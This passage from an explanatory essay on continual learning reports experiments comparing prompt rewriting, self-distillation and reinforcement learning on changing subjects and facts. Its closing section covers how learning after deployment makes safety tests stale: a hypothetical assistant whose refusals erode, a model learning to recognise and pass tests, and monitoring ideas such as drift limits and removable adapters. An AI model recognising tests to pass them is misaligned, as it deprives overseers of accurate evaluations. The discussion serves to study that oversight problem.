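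But the fixed weights in that comparison have no memory of recent events. A frozen network that receives the last colour as input can also predict that the next one will be the same, and be right 90% of the time. A language model's context gives it far more recent information than that. The 2007 result is therefore a good argument for adapting during use, but a weaker one for doing so by changing weights.

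### New subjects and changed facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on forgetting. It defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, and distinguishes moving to new subjects from staying with one subject while the facts or data change. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Some rewrite the prompt, some change the weights and others compress the context.

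In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer questions about biology. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that Fast-Slow Training uses, improved performance in finance by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A developer could avoid this loss by saving the finance prompt, provided the system has a way to select it when needed. Self-distillation, which trains on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier outputs, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

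Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. For each of three pairs of consecutive monthly Wikipedia snapshots, the researchers took 500 facts that had changed. They scored the methods from 0 to 1 on these facts and on facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over the three rounds. Prompt rewriting learned the most new facts but scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning gained less on the new facts, 1.6 percentage points on average, but it did the least harm to the old ones among the methods that changed the weights permanently.

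The third test was to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. This is hard, and an untrained model was right about half the time. Reinforcement learning made the model worse because luck determined many of its rewards. After training with self-distillation on successive years up to 2020, the model predicted later years correctly about 62% of the time. However, each additional year of training left fewer later years to test on, so part of that improvement may be chance.

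The best method therefore depends on what changes. In the earlier calculation, storing an answer took less computation from the 21st case on. But if the fact behind the answer changes after 15 cases, storing it saves no computation and leaves the system with a false answer. Facts that change often are better kept in a file that the system can consult.

The last test, which was the closest to office work, required a model to carry out linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written guide based on earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on successful examples from a stronger system raised the 8-billion-weight model's success on such chains from zero to 40.0%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

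These experiments show little about search, because the 8-billion-weight model answered the questions in the first three tests without writing out any reasoning first. Larger models that reason at length might work out some of what this one had to learn.

### Testing a system that changes

An article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate how continued learning could make safety tests out of date. CodeBot passes its tests and then learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with good reason to ask. CodeBot learns that objections are usually legitimate, so it gradually refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the test report no longer describes the system in use.

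Repeated testing has limited value because a model that learns from everything it encounters may also learn to recognize tests and pass them. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that keep learning from the parts that preserve safe behaviour. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal still exist, although researchers don't yet have reliable tools for tracking them as a model learns.

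Some of the methods above would make this easier. Doc-to-LoRA leaves the original weights alone, so an operator can remove a harmful adapter much as they would delete a file. An operator could also measure drift with KL divergence, as Tiwari and colleagues did, but they used ordinary test questions. A model could stay close to the original on those questions and still change a great deal on a few dangerous requests.

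A frozen model's behaviour can also change as its notes and context accumulate, but an evaluator can read the notes. A new ability in the weights is harder to notice, and it may be an ability to plan. Before Fast-Slow Training, the model in the path-finding puzzle failed almost every time. An evaluator would reasonably have reported that it couldn't find paths, but that report would have been out of date about 50 updates later.
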